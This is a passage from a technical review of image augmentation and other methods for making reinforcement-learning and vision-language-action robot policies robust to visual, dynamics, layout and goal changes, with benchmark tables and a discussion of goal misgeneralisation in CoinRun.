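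Comparing short and long plans in changed scenes would directly test the compounding explanation. Park and colleagues trained VIGOR with 3, 5 and 10 prediction steps on one task from each benchmark. The agents reached similar returns, but more slowly with longer plans. However, they report only learning curves, so the effect of longer plans in a changed scene remains unknown.

### VIGOR with DreamerV3

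DreamerV3 instead uses its learned model to train an actor on predicted sequences of features, and the actor then chooses actions without planning. The features at each step also depend on those from the previous step, so a wrong encoding can affect later decisions. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing images. Because it represents features as probability distributions, its version of the DC loss uses KL divergences instead of squared distances.

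Adding VIGOR to DreamerV3 raised its average score from 635.3 to 767.8 on DMControl and from 64.3 to 98.1 on Robosuite, without any tuning for that agent. Scores improved on every DMControl task. On Robosuite, door opening rose from 35.0 to 175.2, but lifting fell from 23.7 to 12.6 and peg-in-hole barely changed. Training returns were lower with VIGOR on door opening and a running task.

These gains suggest that VIGOR's losses can help other model-based agents. They also show that VIGOR's benefit does not come only from protecting the plans an agent makes when choosing an action, since DreamerV3 makes no such plans.

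### Comparison with Dr. G

Dr. G, the method in *Dream to Generalize*, had already tackled the same problem of training a model-based agent in a clean scene and testing it in a changed one. It builds on the original Dreamer, removes the image reconstruction, and makes two versions of every image, one shifted and one blended with a photograph. Three losses replace the reconstruction:

- The encoder has to match the features of the shifted and blended versions of the same image.
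- The dynamics model has to predict features that match the encoder's output for the blended image.
- A further network has to work out which action the agent took from two consecutive predictions.

The first two losses are contrastive, so the features must match the right image better than they match the others in the batch. If $s_+$ is the similarity to the right image and $s_i$ the similarity to another, the loss is

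$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

If the similarity is 2 for the right image and 0 for each of three others, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. VIGOR needs no such comparisons. It also trains its predictions to match features from weakly altered images, whereas Dr. G's prediction loss uses strongly altered ones.

In its original tests, with three training runs per task, Dr. G averaged 560 over six DMControl tasks in video_easy and 509 in video_hard. SODA averaged 493 and 244. Dr. G's average fell much less when the video covered the whole background. SODA did better on two of the tasks in video_easy.

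VIGOR did better than Dr. G when Park and colleagues ran both, but the methods use different underlying agents as well as different losses. On three tasks, VIGOR did worse with a contrastive loss in place of its ES loss, which suggests that the ES loss helps.

Published Robosuite scores for the two methods are not comparable. *Dream to Generalize* reports that Dr. G scored between 307 and 465 at opening a door, depending on the scene's difficulty. In the rerun by Park and colleagues, Dr. G averaged 13.2 on a task with the same name. Neither source explains the difference, which is far larger than the gap between VIGOR and any other agent in the rerun.

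## Augmentation when fine-tuning pretrained robot models

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and learned a single task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead starts as a model trained on images and text from the internet, which developers then train further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting policy turns a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into motor commands.

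A developer can adapt a VLA to a new task in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, it attempts the task and receives a reward for success. The VLA is the actor, and a small added network called the value head is the critic, which uses the VLA's internal features to estimate the expected return.

### How fragile these models are

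*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that have learned from millions of photographs ignore changes such as a different table colour. It evaluated ten VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks on which the best models succeed in more than 95% of attempts. Seven factors were varied, one at a time. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | RIPT-VLA |
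|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 58.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 36.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 80.1% |
| Light | 4.4% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 87.9% |
| Background textures | 25.3% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 90.4% |
| Sensor noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
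| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

Changes to the camera and the robot's starting pose caused the worst failures. Some camera changes were large, moving the camera up to twice as far away or well around the scene, but others only turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. Most of the newer models performed much better under new lighting and backgrounds, the changes that photometric augmentation imitates best.

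Part of that resilience comes from a camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

Some of the apparent robustness to new wording was misleading. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without any instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot often reached for the original object. The models also performed better with extra objects on the table than with a target that had moved, so they may have memorised where the target usually stands.

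Fei and colleagues turned these tests into a benchmark of 10,030 task variants. They then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes. Its overall success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With new camera positions it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with new starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the training and test variations, so these gains apply to kinds of change included in the model's training data.

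More recent models have higher baseline scores. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model without extra training on varied scenes scores 80.0% on the full benchmark, compared with 96.8% on the original tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own method and 85.7% for π0.5, a successor to π0, but notes that changes of viewpoint remain difficult.

### Reinforcement learning without augmentation

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of fine-tuning by training OpenVLA to pick up an object and put it on a plate, either from 16,000 demonstrations or with PPO. Both versions trained with 16 table surfaces and 16 objects. Four of the tests blended a texture over either the objects and the robot or the whole image, with a weight of 0.3 (weak) or 0.5 (strong), much as random overlay does. The percentages in brackets were calculated for this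 report and show the share of its training score that each model kept.

| Test | Supervised | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table surface | 71.9% (92%) | 84.4% (90%) |
| Weak texture on objects | 71.9% (92%) | 83.3% (89%) |
| Strong texture on objects | 55.7% (71%) | 63.0% (67%) |
| Weak texture on whole image | 70.8% (91%) | 85.4% (91%) |
| Strong texture on whole image | 50.5% (65%) | 66.7% (71%) |
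| New robot starting pose | 33.9% (43%) | 79.7% (85%) |

PPO gave higher success rates in every visual test, but mainly because it produced a better policy to begin with. The two models lost similar shares of their scores when the picture changed. But with a new starting pose, the PPO model kept about twice as large a share of its score as the other model, probably because the robot had tried many positions during training and learned to recover from mistakes.

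Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a model robust to visual changes beyond the variety already present in training. The LIBERO-Plus results are consistent with this. RIPT-VLA, the only model there to use reinforcement learning, scored 68.4% overall, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

### Augmenting the actor, the critic or both

Grooten and Vanschoren tested whether image augmentation could supply the missing robustness in two models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia. Both models had already learned from demonstrations of LIBERO-Spatial, ten tasks with the same objects in different arrangements. The researchers trained them further with PPO for up to 300 epochs, with 512 attempts per epoch. They froze the backbone, the large part that processes images and text, and trained only the value head and the part that produces actions.

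Both models produce actions by flow matching. The action head starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of motor commands, in three steps for π0.5 and four for GR00T N1.5. This procedure doesn't give the probability of the resulting action, which PPO needs, so the method adds random noise to the refinement during training. The probability can then be calculated from normal distributions.

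The robot always acted on clean images, and PPO used altered ones only when updating the networks. Overlay blended a photograph into the camera images with a weight of a = 0.5, using different crops of the same photograph for the robot's two cameras. Random shift moved each 224 × 224 image by up to 10 pixels, independently for the two cameras. When only the critic received altered images, it trained on the clean and altered versions with equal weight, as in SVEA. The test was one attempt at each of 1,662 LIBERO-Plus variants of the training tasks. The mean weights the five kinds of change equally.

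| Model and training | Original tasks | Textures | Light | Layout | Camera | Noise | Mean of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π0.5** | | | | | | | |
| Before PPO | 78.8% | 89.2% | 83.6% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 56.7% |
| PPO on clean images | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 92.2% | 45.7% | 40.7% | 73.9% |
| Critic, overlay | 98.0% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 55.1% | 67.8% | 81.7% |
| Critic, shift | 95.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 78.9% |
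| Critic, both types | 93.6% | 96.5% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 48.4% | 49.3% | 75.9% |
| Actor, overlay | 11.0% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Actor and critic, overlay | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| **GR00T N1.5** | | | | | | | |
| Before PPO | 42.0% | 41.2% | 31.5% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 23.4% | 27.0% |
| PPO on clean images | 95.4% | 90.4% | 87.7% | 62.3% | 39.4% | 50.4% | 66.0% |
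| Critic, overlay | 97.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 61.6% | 34.0% | 59.3% | 66.0% |
| Critic, shift | 96.4% | 93.1% | 92.5% | 77.1% | 58.8% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Critic, both types | 95.4% | 87.7% | 91.4% | 67.5% | 42.3% | 55.8% | 69.0% |
| Actor, overlay | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Actor and critic, overlay | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

When the actor was given altered images, both models lost the ability to do even the original tasks. Grooten and Vanschoren stopped three of these four runs after 100 epochs.

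Augmenting only the critic with overlay raised π0.5's mean success by 7.8 points. About 70% of that gain came from tests with sensor noise, which includes blur and colour distortion, and most of the rest came from tests with changed camera positions. Success with new textures, lighting and layouts was already above 92%, so it had little room to improve.

Overlay did not improve GR00T N1.5 on average, because losses on camera position and textures cancelled its gain on sensor noise. Shift raised the model's mean by 10 points, with the largest gains on camera position and layout. For both models, combining overlay and shift worked less well than using the better one alone.

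PPO without augmentation improved π0.5 by 17 points and GR00T N1.5 by 39, more than augmentation added. The starting checkpoints were weak, and success on the original tasks also rose steeply. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' comparison, where PPO's higher scores in changed scenes also came mostly from a better policy overall.

Grooten and Vanschoren also varied the strength of overlay for π0.5, again for the critic only:

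| Photograph's share, a | Camera | Noise | Mean of all five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlay | 45.7% | 40.7% | 73.9% |
| 0.10 | 50.5% | 53.0% | 77.0% |
| 0.25 | 52.4% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| 0.50 | 55.1% | 67.8% | 81.7% |
| 0.75 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 80.6% |
| 0.90 | 51.3% | 51.6% | 76.6% |

A moderate strength worked best, but even a = 0.9, where the scene is barely visible, gave a higher score than no augmentation.

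### Why this differs from the advice for SADA

SADA trains both the actor and the critic on augmented images and does better than SVEA, which augments only the critic's images. Grooten and Vanschoren found the opposite for vision-language-action models (VLAs), but their experiment differs from SADA's in several ways, any of which could explain the result.

The most likely cause is that altered images distort PPO's probability ratio. SADA's agents learn from a replay buffer and do not use this ratio. In the π0.5 runs with augmented actors, PPO clipped more of the updates and each update changed the policy more, but the reward did not improve. These measurements fit the explanation but do not prove it, because a failing policy could produce the same pattern for another reason.

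The action head may worsen the distortion. Both models produce five actions at a time, and PPO calculates one probability for the whole group. If an altered image makes each action 20% less likely, the group's probability falls to 0.8⁵ (about a third) of its original value, which is far outside PPO's usual limits.

The actor-only test also differed from SADA's design because it trained the VLA's actor only on altered images, whereas SADA trains its actor on clean and altered images together. SADA did much worse when its actor received only altered images and the critic judged the actions from those images. Grooten and Vanschoren did not test a mixture of clean and altered images for the actor, a weaker overlay, a small shift or DrAC's consistency penalties. Their result is strong evidence against feeding heavily altered images directly into PPO's actor, but it does not rule out every way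 of training the actor on them.

The frozen backbone raises a separate question, which is why augmenting the critic helped at all. In SVEA, the critic's loss trains an encoder that the actor also uses. A frozen backbone blocks that route. Grooten and Vanschoren propose that the critic helps by improving PPO's estimate of the advantage. In its simplest form, this is

$$A=r+\gamma V(o')-V(o)$$

Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the critic values the current image at 0.60 and the next at 0.70. The advantage is +0.09, so PPO makes the action more likely. If the critic undervalues the next image at 0.55, the advantage becomes −0.06 and PPO makes this good action less likely. A more reliable critic would therefore train a better actor.

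This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The robot collected its experience from clean images, so the advantages were calculated from the critic's estimates for clean images only. Training on altered images could still improve those estimates, for instance by preventing overfitting, and π0.5's higher success on the original tasks is consistent with this. But it doesn't explain why overlay helped so much with sensor noise, where the actor has to process the noisy images without the critic.

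The two models also differ in where the value head gets its features. In π0.5 they come from the backbone, but in GR00T N1.5 they come from the action head, which was still learning. The critic's loss could then change layers that the actor uses, unless the code blocks this. Grooten and Vanschoren suggest repeating the experiments with a trainable backbone, and expect larger gains. Comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns, with and without augmentation, would test their explanation more directly.

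### How reliable the gains are

Grooten and Vanschoren trained each version only once, because training is expensive. They ran the full test twice on one fixed policy for each model, and the scores differed by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T N1.5. These differences measure how much results vary when the same policy is retested, not how much they would vary if the model were trained again.

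The actor's collapse is convincing despite this, since it happened in all four runs and was almost total. The gains from augmenting the critic are less certain. All seven π0.5 versions with an augmented critic scored higher than the version without, but they share a single baseline, so one unlucky baseline run would make all seven look better. On camera position and sensor noise, the gains also depend on how long the model was trained. The unaugmented model led for much of training, by up to 12 points at epoch 200, and the augmented one overtook it only in the last quarter.

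The headline gains of 7.8 and 10.0 points also depend on using the test results to choose the best augmentation type for each model. Averaged over overlay, shift and their combination, the gains are 4.9 points for π0.5 and 4.3 for GR00T N1.5. These averages are a better guide to what a developer could expect without knowing in advance which type suits the model.

Grooten and Vanschoren recommend choosing the type of augmentation that resembles the change the model handles worst. The rule is reasonable, but they derived it from the same two models and the same test. Anyone who follows it should use one set of changed scenes to identify the model's weakness and another to measure the gain.

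The experiments cover one simulated benchmark and one learning algorithm. The starting checkpoint also matters, because a stronger model might gain less from augmentation. *ΔWAM* reports a success rate of 85.7% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, higher than the 81.7% that π0.5 reached in these experiments with augmentation, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different tasks and changes.

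### Losses that compare pairs of images

A developer can also train the actor on altered images through a separate loss. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, introduced PAIR-VLA, which adds two losses to PPO and leaves PPO's own objective on the original images. For each image o, it makes two others:

- $o_{\text{same}}$ has a different background and no distracting objects, so the right action stays the same.
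- $o_{\text{diff}}$ shows the target object in a different position, so the right action may change.

The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,\text{KL}\big[\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o_{\text{same}})\big]-\beta\,\min\!\Big(c,\ \text{KL}\big[\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o_{\text{diff}})\big]\Big)$$

The first added term, the invariance loss, pulls the actions for the original image towards those for the simpler one. DrAC has a similar penalty but adjusts the output for the altered image instead. The second term, the sensitivity loss, pushes apart the actions for the two object positions, up to a limit c that keeps training stable. Ordinary augmentation has no equivalent of this second term because it only trains a policy to ignore certain changes.

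Peng and colleagues tested PAIR-VLA on a simulated pick-and-place task, with three training runs for each version. The table gives success rates for π0.5.

| Training | New table texture | New light | New object position | More clutter | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 28.5% | 56.5% | 36.5% | 46.3% |
| PPO with invariance loss | 72.9% | 44.6% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| PPO with sensitivity loss | 64.0% | 33.5% | 53.3% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
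| PPO with both | 80.2% | 51.7% | 69.4% | 50.2% | 62.9% |

With OpenVLA, the mean rose from 77.9% to 87.0%. Most of the gain came from the invariance loss, which helped with new lighting even though the paired images did not differ in lighting. The sensitivity loss was meant to help with new object positions, but used alone it slightly lowered success on them, possibly because it rewards any difference between the two actions, including a wrong one, and relies on PPO's reward to find the right action.

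In another test, the paired images showed the scene from camera angles of up to 20 degrees. Within that range, π0.5 did no better than with plain PPO (70.4% against 71.0%). At 28 degrees, its success rate was 32.9%, compared with 20.6% with plain PPO.

These results show that a PPO actor can learn from altered images without collapsing. The loss may not be the only reason it stays stable, because PAIR-VLA also adapts π0.5's backbone, which Grooten and Vanschoren froze. Peng and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO but not with critic-only augmentation, so their results do not show which is better. PAIR-VLA is also harder to set up because it needs a mask that separates the robot and the relevant objects from the background, and a way to show the target in a new position. A simulator provides both exactly, but on a real robot a segmentation model would have to estimate the masks.

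### Penalising sensitivity and training in stages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, took a different approach, aimed at noise in the robot's sensors and motors. They add two penalties to PPO:

$$R_{\text{Jac}}=\min\!\Big(\big\|\nabla_{s}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big\|^2,\ G_{\max}\Big),\qquad R_{\text{smooth}}=\big\|\mu(s)-\mu_{\text{old}}(s)\big\|^2$$

The first penalty measures how sharply the action's probability changes when the input s changes slightly, and is capped to prevent extreme values. The second measures how far the policy's average action μ has moved from that of an earlier version. The robot also trains with noise in its observations and actions.

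RobustVLA runs several attempts from the same start and calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the others from its own. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. This calculation takes the place of a critic, so RobustVLA has no critic to augment.

Zhang and colleagues support the penalties with a bound on the loss of return, but the bound includes a factor of $L^H$, where L is how much the environment can amplify an error at each step and H is the number of steps. With L = 1.1 and H = 100, this factor is about 13,800, so the bound is of little use for long tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that RobustVLA was more robust to noise than earlier methods. The first penalty concerns small changes to images the robot has seen, so there is less reason to expect robustness to a new background or a moved camera.

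*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the model trains on demonstrations with altered instructions, then on demonstrations with altered images, and the alterations grow stronger in three phases. For a blocked view, for example, the strength is the share of the image covered. In the second stage, the model trains on clean demonstrations to recover precision it may have lost. Xie and colleagues defined 28 kinds of alteration, 12 of text and 16 of images, and kept some of them for testing only.

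| Model | Largest gain, alterations used in training | Largest gain, new alterations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.6 points | 7.8 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.5 points | 13.8 points |
| π0 | 16.5 points | 5.6 points |

These are the largest gains, not averages, so they cannot be compared with the other methods' means. Xie and colleagues also report tests on a physical robot arm, which the studies of critic-only augmentation and PAIR-VLA lack.

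STRONG-VLA gives altered images directly to the policy, which caused collapse under PPO. This can work in supervised fine-tuning because the demonstration supplies the action to copy and the loss does not compare old and new probabilities. A developer who has demonstrations can therefore train on altered images before starting reinforcement learning. During PPO, critic-only augmentation is the simplest addition, but it requires a second pass through the backbone for each training image. PAIR-VLA is better supported by repeated training runs, and is worth the extra work if a simulator can supply the paired images.

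## Changes that image augmentation does not cover, and what can be used instead

In both small networks and large pretrained models, image augmentation only alters the images of situations the agent has already been in. It adds no new situations, physical responses or rewards.

### What an altered image leaves unchanged

Augmentation turns a stored record (o, a, r, o′) into (t(o), a, r, t(o′)), which changes only how the two states look. The copies contain no information about states the agent has never visited, or about what an action would do in a familiar state under different physics.

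Consider a policy that drives a 1 kg cart to a mark on a track, using a motor that pushes or brakes with a force of 2 newtons. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the cart speeds up or slows down at 2 m/s². At a speed of v = 1 m/s, its stopping distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\,(F/m)}=\frac{1^2}{2\times 2}=0.25\text{ m}$$

The policy therefore learns to brake 0.25 m before the mark. If someone then hides another kilogram inside the cart, the cart looks the same but accelerates half as much under the same force. It needs 0.5 m to stop, so it ends up 0.25 m past the mark.

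Recolouring the training images cannot prepare the policy for a heavier cart, because the cart in every copy still stops in 0.25 m. Shifting the images doesn't help either, since all the frames in a stack move together and the cart appears to slow down at the same rate. A developer could redraw the cart to show it travelling further, but would have to calculate the heavier cart's motion first and correct the rewards afterwards, which amounts to building a simulator.

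Kirk and colleagues sorted methods for zero-shot generalisation by the kind of change used to test them. Researchers had tested most of the augmentation methods in the table only on changes to the image. They had also tested two on new states, such as unseen game levels, but none on changed dynamics or rewards. The lack of tests does not show that augmentation fails under those changes, and it could still help indirectly. For example, an agent that locates a cart more accurately can correct the cart's course sooner, whatever its weight.

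Some evidence suggests that image augmentation helps indirectly with new layouts. Levels in the Procgen game Chaser look much alike but become harder. In scores compiled by Ma and colleagues, PPO averaged 5.0 on unseen levels and UCB-DrAC averaged 6.7, a gap well outside the spread between runs. Cropping works best in this game, and Ma and colleagues attribute its benefit to more efficient learning.

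The nearest evidence on changed dynamics is less encouraging. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to push a cube, either in one scene or in randomly coloured scenes. They then changed the cube's mass, size and friction, the position of the arm's mount and the speed of its gripper, all at once. The ordinary SAC agent, trained in one scene, succeeded in 56% of attempts, and the agent trained on random colours in 50%. With 50 attempts each, the difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the varied colours helped. The simulator produced those colours, so this is not strictly a test of image augmentation, though the encoder received much the same kind of variety.

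### Changed dynamics

The usual remedy is dynamics randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used it to train a robot arm to push a puck to a random spot on a table. At the start of each attempt, the simulator drew a new set of physical parameters μ from a distribution ρ. Training maximised the average return over all of them:

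$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

Here τ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The simulator varied 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kg. The simulator also varied friction, damping, table height, motor response, the time between actions and sensor noise.

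A policy trained this way has to cope with many masses that it cannot observe directly, but it can work them out from experience. If a push of 2 newtons accelerates the cart at 1 m/s², for example, its mass is 2 kg. A stack of images shows the acceleration but not the force, so the policy also needs a record of its own actions. Peng and colleagues therefore fed both the states and the previous actions to a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. During training, the critic also received the true parameters, which made its feedback more useful. The policy never received them, because nobody would know them on a real robot.

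| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised physics, recurrent network | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised physics, last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised physics, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Fixed physics, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The policies in the last two rows differ only in randomisation, which raised success on the real robot from 0% to 67%. The evidence that memory helps is weaker, because the gap between 89% with it and 67% without it is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The best policy also succeeded in 91% of attempts with a packet of crisps stuck under the puck, a change that nobody had simulated exactly.

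Peng and colleagues then retrained the best policy with one parameter at a time held fixed. Success on the real robot fell to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% with no sensor noise. Varying only mass and friction would therefore have left out the two factors that mattered most.

Training took about 100 million steps, which ran in eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. A real arm takes one action every 0.04 seconds, so it would need about 46 days of continuous operation to collect the same amount of experience.

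The policy received positions and speeds from the arm's joints and a motion-capture system. It used no camera images, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when the images change as well. A robot that relies on images would need to train with variation in both the physics and the images.

Varying physical parameters one at a time during training also leaves out their combinations. Kirk and colleagues describe an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 under fixed gravity, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 under fixed friction. That agent has experienced low friction and low gravity separately, but never together. Where the worst case matters more than the average, they point to robust reinforcement learning, which maximises the lowest return across a set of possible physics settings.

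### New layouts

If a robot has never encountered a box between the cube and the disc, its stored data contains no example of pushing the cube around a box, and altering the images will not create one. PAIR-VLA's edited images come closest because they can show the target in a new place, but they do not provide the right action or its result.

The most direct way to prepare for new layouts is to train in more of them. Kirk and colleagues note that more attempts in the same scenes help only up to a point, but even a little more variety between scenes can improve performance. For the cube-pushing robot, that means moving the cube, the disc and a few obstacles between attempts.

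Some layouts drawn at random will be impossible and others trivial. In a maze made of randomly placed blocks, for example, the exit may be walled off. Environment generation methods address this by learning which levels to produce. One such method, PAIRED, generated mazes for training, and its agents did better in unseen mazes than agents trained with ordinary randomisation. These methods need a simulator that lets a program edit the layout in detail. With a physical robot, someone has to rearrange the scene for each new layout, so Kirk and colleagues recommend measuring how many training scenes a method needs as well as how many steps.

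An agent can also gather more varied experience within the scenes it already has. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that extra exploration works like augmentation of states, because the agent learns what to do from more starting points. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines how exploration and the choice of stored experience affect performance in new settings. OpenVLA's results are consistent with this idea, because the model handled new starting poses much better after learning by trial and error than after copying demonstrations.

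### Changed goals

If the target changes and the cube has to go to the blue disc, the policy has to receive that information somehow. Peng and colleagues made the target position an input to the policy and chose a new target for each attempt.

They also used hindsight experience replay, a form of data augmentation that does create new rewards. Suppose the robot tried to push the puck to point A, but the puck stopped at B. The algorithm stores the attempt a second time with B as the target and recalculates the rewards, so the failure becomes an example of how to reach B. This is possible because the reward is simply 0 if the puck is within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. Relabelling would be harder for a goal such as "tidy the table".

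For goals given in words, Kirk and colleagues cite two methods that used pretrained language models and improved performance on unfamiliar instructions. However, an instruction is useful only if the policy responds to it, and models in the LIBERO-Plus tests often did not.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when the intended goal has stayed the same. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. This resembles observational overfitting, except that the agent competently does the wrong thing instead of losing its skill.

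Langosco and colleagues' main experiment used CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right earned exactly the same reward as going to the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

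This can be hard to see from the score alone. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

To separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

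$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The method compares two probabilities for the agent's path. The first assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and the second that it is following an arbitrary policy d, which need not be directed at any goal. The weights η express how plausible each R or d was before the path was observed. If the return is low but the first probability is higher than the second, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 7% for an agent that had lost its way. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, where an assessor can instead record where each failed attempt ended.

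Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in three other tasks:

- In one maze, the agent trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese moved, the agent still went to the corner.
- In another maze, the target was a yellow line. Faced with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases), so it had learned to follow colour instead of shape.
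- In a third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and chests were plentiful in training. When keys were plentiful instead, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless.

Augmentation could break some of these associations but not others. The answers below follow from how the transformations work and are not experimental results.

| Cue that accompanied reward | Could image augmentation break the association? |
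|---|---|
| The line's yellow colour | Probably, if shape is what matters. Random convolution changes the colour and keeps the shape. |
| The wall beside the coin | Partly. Cutout can hide the wall, but the coin still stands at the end of the level. |
| The right-hand end or top right corner | No. Going there earns the reward in every altered copy. |
| Collecting keys | No. Altered images do not change how many keys the agent needs. |

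Flipping CoinRun's images and swapping the left and right actions would put the coin on the left in half the data. The agent could then no longer rely on going right, but it could still learn to run to the far end. Pasting a coin into the middle of stored images would be worse, because the recorded agent would run through it without receiving a reward. Training on that data would teach an agent to ignore coins.

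Even where augmentation can help, the designer has to know which cue the agent should use. In the yellow-line maze, random convolution would be a mistake if the agent were meant to seek yellow things instead of lines.

Training on more varied levels is a more direct remedy. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A few exceptions may not always be enough, though. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the corner, and the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The 2023 CoinRun paper describes another remedy, an agent called ACE that continues to learn in the test levels without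 receiving rewards there.

The actor and the critic can also learn to rely on different cues. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to images from the end of the level, and adding a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. Inferring the policy's goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have been misleading.

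### Visual changes nobody anticipated

Augmentation can cover changes in appearance, but Ma and colleagues note that it works best when the designer knows in advance what will change, as in DMControl-GB. A robot may encounter glare or a dirty lens that its designer did not anticipate.

One response is to let the encoder adapt during use. Policy adaptation during deployment (PAD), the method that Hansen, Jangir and colleagues introduced, needs no reward in the new scene. During training, the encoder f serves both the policy and a second network, p, which looks at two consecutive images and estimates the action between them. This is called inverse dynamics prediction, and its loss is

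$$L=\big\|a_t-p\big(f(o_t),f(o_{t+1})\big)\big\|^2$$

The robot always has a record of the action it took, so it can calculate this loss anywhere. After each step in the new scene, PAD updates f and p once to reduce the loss and leaves the policy's layers unchanged. Suppose new lighting alters the features so that p predicts a push to the right when the robot pushed left. Training f to correct that error should restore the information about movement that the policy also uses, but the new features are not guaranteed to suit the policy.

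Hansen and colleagues compared PAD with three other agents. Two were the SAC agents described earlier, and the third trained with inverse dynamics prediction but did not adapt. They trained all the agents in simulation, then tested them on a pushing task with a real robot arm, with 25 attempts per condition. The last row of the table comes from the simulated test of changed dynamics.

| Test | SAC | SAC with random colours | Inverse dynamics, no adaptation | PAD |
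|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, ordinary table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Real arm, patterned tablecloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Real arm, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |
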